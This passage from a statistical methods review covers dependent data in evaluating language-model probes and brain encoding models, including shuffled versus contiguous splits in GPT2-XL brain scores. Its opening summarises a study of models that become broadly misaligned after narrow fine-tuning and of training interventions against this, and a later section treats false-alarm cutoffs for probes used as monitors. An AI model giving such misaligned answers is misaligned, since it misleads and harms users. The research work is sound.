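The same problem arises when the rows are answers instead of tokens. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studies language models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad advice. Another model judges their answers to test prompts. Nadaf's unit of analysis is the prompt, together with its paraphrases and all answers to them:

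| experiment | judged answers | prompts | answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| first training step | 5,200 | 8 | 650 |
| interventions | 2,100 | 83 | 25 |
| mixtures of training topics | 670 | 52 | 13 |

Counting each answer as a unit would have overstated the number of independent units by a factor of up to 650. If all answers to a prompt were alike, the standard error would be too small by a factor of √650, or about 25. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same prompt, the 5,200 answers would carry about as much information as 79 independent ones. Using prompts as the unit works in both cases because the variation between prompts already reflects any such correlation.

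In the intervention experiment, 27.7% of the misaligned model's answers were misaligned, with a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating 2,100 answers as independent would give an interval of roughly ±1.9 percentage points, less than a third as wide. The main result doesn't depend on the width of the interval, because an intervention during training reduced the rate to zero for all 83 prompts.

Weaker results do depend on the unit of analysis. One intervention restricted how training could change the model's weights and lowered a measure of misalignment. The p-value was 0.033 with the 195 test items as units and 0.052 with the 75 prompts they came from, even though the estimated effect was larger in the second analysis. Another test asked whether editing the weights could remove the misalignment without removing the model's ability to write a villain. The interval for this selective effect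 ruled out effects above a limit Nadaf had set in advance when test items were the units, but it extended past the limit when prompts were, so Nadaf reports only that the test found no effect.

In the extreme case, every row is a copy of the same prompt. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, use prompts made of repeated symbols. Three of their four ways of ordering the symbols allow only one prompt for each count, so a batch repeats that prompt. When they compare two methods on a fixed number of attention heads, they give a confidence interval over prompts only for the random ordering.

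### Thresholds set at a percentile

A developer who uses a probe as a monitor has to choose a cutoff. A common choice is the 95th percentile of the scores on harmless text, which should produce false alarms on 5% of harmless tokens. The actual rate varies with the texts used to set the cutoff. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that for many groups of m rows, n rows in total and a target fraction p,

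> variance of the fraction below the cutoff ≈ p(1 − p)/n · [1 + (m − 1) · rho_p]

This has the form of the ordinary design effect, but rho_p is the correlation between whether one row of a group falls below the cutoff and whether another row does. It can differ greatly from the correlation between their scores. In Noonan's example, each group has two rows. One score is uniform between 0 and 1, and the other is equally likely to be the same number or 1 minus that number. The scores have a correlation of 0, but both exceed 0.9 in 5% of groups, compared with 1% for independent scores. At that cutoff, rho_p is therefore 4/9, and the variance is 44% larger than it would be with independent scores.

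The effective sample size also changes with the percentile. Noonan scored 14,041 sentences from 946 documents with a model that finds names in text, then repeatedly drew whole documents until they had about 1,000 sentences:

| percentile | rho_p | independent sentences that 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.135 | 217 |
| 80th | 0.083 | 326 |
| 90th | 0.037 | 485 |
| 95th | 0.027 | 621 |

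At the 95th percentile, the false-alarm rate therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for independent sentences. In the example with groups of two, rho_p rises toward higher percentiles, so the decline seen here isn't a general rule.

Noonan also derives a more cautious cutoff that works for any dependence within groups, as long as the groups are independent. With 1,000 texts of 500 tokens, the developer would use the 98.9th percentile to be 95% sure that at least 95% of new tokens fall below the cutoff. The derivation assumes that all rows have the same distribution, but hidden states at different positions have different distributions. Shuffling the tokens within each text meets this assumption by giving every row the same mixture of positions. The guarantee then covers only new texts with that mixture, so a monitor calibrated on short texts could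 have a different false-alarm rate on long ones.

If a text is flagged whenever any of its tokens scores above the cutoff, the false-alarm rate per token doesn't determine the rate per text. At 0.1% per token, 39% of harmless 500-token texts would be flagged if false alarms were independent, but only 0.1% if they always affected every token of a text. The developer can avoid this uncertainty by setting the cutoff using only the highest score from each text, which leaves one datapoint per text.

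### Near-copies and new domains

A grouped split can still put nearly the same content in both the training and test sets if the data includes copies of an article, translations or separate windows from one document. Yen's paired prompts would cause the same problem if the analyst grouped rows only by prompt. The solution is to group rows at the highest level at which they are related, as Nadaf does by keeping paraphrases together, but this can leave few groups. Noonan analyses questions about 1,204 paragraphs from only 35 articles, and warns against treating the paragraphs as independent for that reason.

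Even with truly separate groups, the test texts resemble the training texts in source, format and topic. All of Enouen and Galhotra's prompts use the same sentence pattern, so their test covers new combinations of objects and boxes but not new wording.

Yen's results show how much this can matter. After training the probe on NQ-Swap, Yen applied it to a different task, in which the model split biographies with one altered date into separate claims. The probe had to distinguish claims where the model had restored the true date from claims where it had copied the altered one:

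| layer | accuracy on held-out NQ-Swap examples | AUC on the biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 28 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The layer with the higher held-out accuracy did much worse on the new task. Even the high AUC should be compared with the AUCs of random directions, the middle 95% of which scored between 0.09 and 0.91 at layer 28. The probe scored above that range, but after correction for the number of layers tested, its advantage was significant for only two of the three ways Yen drew random directions.

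Yen also trained probes on the biography claims themselves, keeping all claims about a person on the same side of the split. These probes had an AUC of at least 0.98 on the same task at every layer. But they did just as well at identifying which of two versions of the biographies a claim came from, so a near-perfect score on a grouped split doesn't show which difference a probe detects. Testing a probe on new domains requires holding out whole domains, and the number of domains then limits what the test can show.

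## Predicting brain recordings from hidden states

Neuroscientists use hidden states much as probe builders do, but they fit the regression to predict the brain activity of people who read or hear the text, rather than to predict a property of the text. The brain recordings also depend on each other, since each resembles the one from a few seconds earlier, partly for reasons unrelated to the text.

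### Encoding models and brain scores

In a typical experiment, participants read or listen to a text in a scanner. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. The researcher runs the same text through a language model, takes the hidden states of one layer, and pools the tokens that belong to one brain measurement, for instance by adding up all the hidden states of a sentence. A separate regression for each voxel v then predicts its response to sentence i from the pooled vector h_i:

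> predicted response = w_v · h_i + b_v

GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 1,600 coordinates per hidden state, while some datasets have only a few hundred sentences. Most researchers therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They score the predictions on held-out sentences, either by their correlation with the recorded responses or by

> R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the training average)

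The average over voxels is the model's brain score. Researchers usually compute it for every layer and report the best one.

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues computed brain scores for 43 models on three datasets. GPT2-XL scored highest, and on one dataset it explained all of the variance not due to measurement noise. Models that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores. The researchers took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain processes language.

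### Shuffled and contiguous splits

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same three datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, focusing on one collected by Pereira and colleagues. In the first experiment in that dataset, 9 participants read 96 passages of four sentences. In the second, 6 participants read 72 passages of three or four sentences. Each sentence appeared for four seconds, followed by a four-second gap. The dataset has one response per voxel for each sentence, averaged over three repetitions.

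Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, which assign sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage can appear in both. Feghhi and colleagues later compared these with contiguous splits, which keep each passage within one set.

The early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest under shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest under contiguous splits. Across layers, the two sets of scores were negatively correlated (−0.929 in the first experiment and −0.764 in the second), so a researcher who used shuffled splits to pick the best layer would probably have picked one of the worst under contiguous splits.

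In a larger follow-up, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) combined the two experiments and found the same reversal. The correlation was −0.86 when they averaged the hidden states of a sentence, −0.85 when they summed them, and −0.60 when they used only the last token. If correlation along the text grows with depth in GPT2-XL, as it does in other models, that could raise the late layers' scores under shuffled splits, but it wouldn't explain why the early layers also did well.

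### A feature set that contains no words

To measure how much a model could gain from shuffled splits without representing language, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features from passage boundaries alone. They started with a table that has one row and one column per sentence, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then smoothed the table within each passage, so that each one spread to nearby sentences of the same passage but never to another passage. For two passages of three sentences, the result might look like this:

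| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence A1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sentence A2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sentence A3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sentence B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| sentence B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| sentence B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In Feghhi and colleagues' orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM), rows from the same passage are similar and rows from different passages are perpendicular.

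Under shuffled splits, OASM had a higher brain score than GPT2-XL in both experiments. It explained 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second. Adding GPT2-XL's hidden states to OASM raised the R² by only 15.3% and 37.7%, respectively.

Under contiguous splits, OASM's score is zero by construction. The columns for a held-out passage contain only zeros in the training rows, so the regression can't learn weights for them and predicts the training average.

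Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that the variance OASM and GPT2-XL both explain may still be related to language. Sentences in a passage share a subject, and part of the brain's response to that subject may last through the passage. Shuffled splits can't separate such a response from a drift in the recording that would have occurred with any text.

### Why leakage needs slow variation on both sides

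Suppose that every passage has four sentences and that the test set contains one sentence from each. One voxel's response drifts because the participant's alertness changes, so two responses within a passage have a correlation of r, whatever the text. Suppose also that all four sentences of a passage have the same hidden state, perpendicular to those of other passages. The regression can then recognise the passage but not the sentence. Its best prediction for the test sentence is the average of the three training responses, shrunk toward the overall average, which gives

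> R² = 3r² / (1 + 2r)

For r = 0.5 this is 0.375, although the content of the sentences has no effect on the voxel.

If the drift disappears, r is 0 and so is R². The regression can still identify the passage, but the other three responses carry no information about the fourth. If the drift stays but each sentence has its own hidden state, perpendicular to the others, R² is also 0, because the test sentence's hidden state points in a direction that is absent from the training set.

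| | drifting response (r = 0.5) | independent responses |
|---|---|---|
| same hidden state throughout a passage | 0.375 | 0 |
| a new direction for every sentence | 0 | 0 |

The similarity between hidden states and the similarity between recordings can have different causes. Much of the activity in brain recordings is unrelated to the task, and Feghhi and colleagues argue that shuffled splits let a model predict the part of this activity that lasts through a passage.

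The size of the effect depends on how quickly the recordings change. In a dataset from Fedorenko and colleagues, participants read isolated eight-word sentences while electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded a response to each word. These recordings change faster than fMRI. Layer scores under the two kinds of split correlated at 0.622, and OASM explained 56.8% of what GPT2-XL explained under shuffled splits. In an fMRI dataset from Blank and colleagues, participants listened to stories while being scanned every two seconds, and OASM's R² under shuffled splits was 104 times GPT2-XL's.

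*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) provides a test of attention's role on the Pereira data. With shuffled splits, the brain score was about 0.35 when the model read each sentence after the preceding ones, and about 0.26 when it read each sentence alone. Splitting by passage gave about 0.10. Attention between sentences can't be the main cause of the high scores, because the score was still about 0.26 without it. Sentences from the same passage can still have similar hidden states because they share subject matter.

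Kauf and colleagues add that part of the drop to 0.10 may occur because responses to passages on a new topic are harder to predict. Feghhi and colleagues designed their contiguous splits to limit this problem. The passages cover 24 topics, with three or four passages on each. Each test set contains at most one passage per topic, so the training set always includes other passages on the same topic.

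### Trimmed folds for continuous stories

Many newer experiments use long stories with no short passages to hold out, so researchers cut the recording into blocks of consecutive scans, called contiguous folds, and test on each block in turn. Some leakage remains at the cuts because the blood response to a word lasts for several scans. The regression also usually receives hidden states from several preceding scans, so the first test rows share some vectors with the last training rows. To reduce this leakage, researchers can trim the scans next to each cut, much as they use an exclusion window to leave out neighbours in time when estimating dimension.

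Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) compared the three procedures on two fMRI datasets in *LITcoder*, a software library for encoding models. In one dataset, 18 participants listened to a 56-minute story, and in the other, 49 English speakers listened to *The Little Prince*. On both, scores were substantially lower with contiguous folds than with shuffled folds, and trimming lowered them further.

Shuffling should matter much more than the lack of trimming, judging by a rough count. With a scan every 1.5 seconds, the 56-minute story yields about 2,240 scans, or 448 in each of five folds. If the folds are shuffled, 96% of test scans have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, whereas with contiguous folds fewer than 4% are within 12 seconds of a boundary between folds.

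Even after trimming, a hidden state well inside the test fold may depend, through attention, on words from the training fold. Testing on a separate story avoids this. Binhuraib and colleagues did so with a third dataset, training on 26 stories and testing on one.

### What position, length and single words explain

Even contiguous splits leave open what the regression uses. Feghhi and colleagues compared GPT2-XL with simpler features on the Pereira data, using contiguous splits throughout. They added the features in order of complexity, starting with the sentence's position in its passage and its number of words. Static word vectors, which are the same in every context, came next, followed by vectors for word senses and for syntax. For each step, they calculated how much of GPT2-XL's explained variance the simple features also explain:

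> share = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of the simple features) / (R² of GPT2-XL)

| features | R², first experiment | R², second experiment | share of GPT2-XL's explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| position and length | 0.013 | 0.031 | 39%, 61% |
| with static word vectors | 0.025 | 0.040 | 81%, 90% |
| with word senses and syntax | 0.027 | 0.043 | 90%, 98% |
| GPT2-XL alone | 0.032 | 0.037 | |

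(The shares use the best combination of features for each voxel, so they don't follow directly from the R² columns.)

Position and length also accounted for 98.4% and 100% of the variance explained by an untrained GPT2-XL. Schrimpf and colleagues had interpreted the high scores of untrained models as a sign that the transformer architecture favours brain-like computation. Feghhi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The nonlinear function in the feed-forward network gives every token's vector a positive average component, so the sum of the vectors in a sentence reflects its word count. The position vectors, although random, give similar representations to sentences at the same place in their passages.

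Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to all three datasets. Their baseline combined position with word rate, the number of words per brain measurement, and for the Pereira data they added static word vectors:

| dataset | share explained by OASM, shuffled | share explained by the baseline, contiguous | where GPT2-XL significantly improved on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira, 10 participants | over 80% | over 85% | 3.4% of voxels |
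| Fedorenko, 5 participants | over 50% | over 80% | 4.7% of electrodes |
| Blank, 5 participants | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | no regions |

The significance tests treated sentences, words or scans as independent. Hadidi and colleagues note that this makes small improvements look significant, which favours GPT2-XL. They also repeated the tests on errors averaged within each passage, sentence or 20-second segment.

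The shares are hard to interpret because the formula attributes all overlapping variance to the simple features. If opening sentences tend to introduce a person and later ones describe what the person did, position will predict part of the brain's response to that content. In the Fedorenko data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as participants build up the meaning of the sentence. A position feature can predict this rise even if the cause is linguistic. For the Pereira and Fedorenko data, Hadidi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the brain responds to position itself or to content that varies with it.

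### The dispute over the remaining similarity

Researchers on both sides agree that shuffled splits inflate brain scores. Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who builds encoding models, reviewed an earlier version of Hadidi and colleagues' study in *Open reviews* (2025). He called its methodological criticism "unequivocally correct" but objected to extending it to the whole field, and named several laboratories that use contiguous folds or separate test stories. Hadidi and colleagues later surveyed 28 studies that used other datasets and found shuffled splits in only one. One of the other 27, *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*, analyzed electrode recordings during conversations using ten contiguous folds.

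Researchers agree less about the 2021 study's conclusions. Using contiguous splits and the best pooling method for each model, Hadidi and colleagues found no significant correlation between brain scores and next-word prediction among models that use context. Models that read only from left to right no longer had a consistent advantage over those that read in both directions. Nastase replied that the three datasets are small and unusual, and that studies with about 100 participants, or with five hours of stories per participant, did find the correlation. Hadidi and colleagues accept that evidence from other datasets tends to support the correlation, and limit their conclusion to the three they analysed.

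These results don't establish the stronger claim that little similarity between models and brains remains. Under contiguous splits, GPT2-XL still scored significantly above OASM, which scored zero, on all three datasets, and models that use context consistently outperformed static word vectors. Binhuraib and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Pythia also outperformed word rate and static vectors on three story datasets, using trimmed folds or a separate test story. But they scored each feature set separately, so their comparison doesn't show how much the language models add beyond the simple features combined.

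*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) applied a stricter standard to other recordings of people following films and stories. It compared the scores of eight small language models with those of up to nine kinds of control, including random features with matching autocorrelation. Positive scores were widespread, but in two datasets only 67 of 432 combinations of model, layer and score type (16%) met the criterion for outperforming the controls.

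That criterion is strict because it compares the model with the best-scoring control in each case. If a language model and nine controls were equally good, the model would come first only 10% of the time. Some controls also keep much of the language, such as hidden states computed with the context reset at each sentence, so a tie with one of them doesn't mean the prediction is unrelated to language. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026), which also reports a negative result under strict controls, acknowledges that such controls can absorb genuine language-related variance.

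A model can also score highly on new text while working differently from the brain, since both may track the same properties of the text. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) nevertheless regard language models as a promising way to capture the internal processes of the brain's language network, citing the variance in brain recordings that the models explain. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that the correspondence between models and the brain is specific to models trained on human language, but also that positional information is key to it.

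Nastase proposes stricter tests of what a regression has learned. Researchers can reset the model's context at the start of each test fold, so that no hidden state in the test set depends on training text. They can also test only on words absent from the training set, so that the regression can't succeed by learning a typical response to each word.
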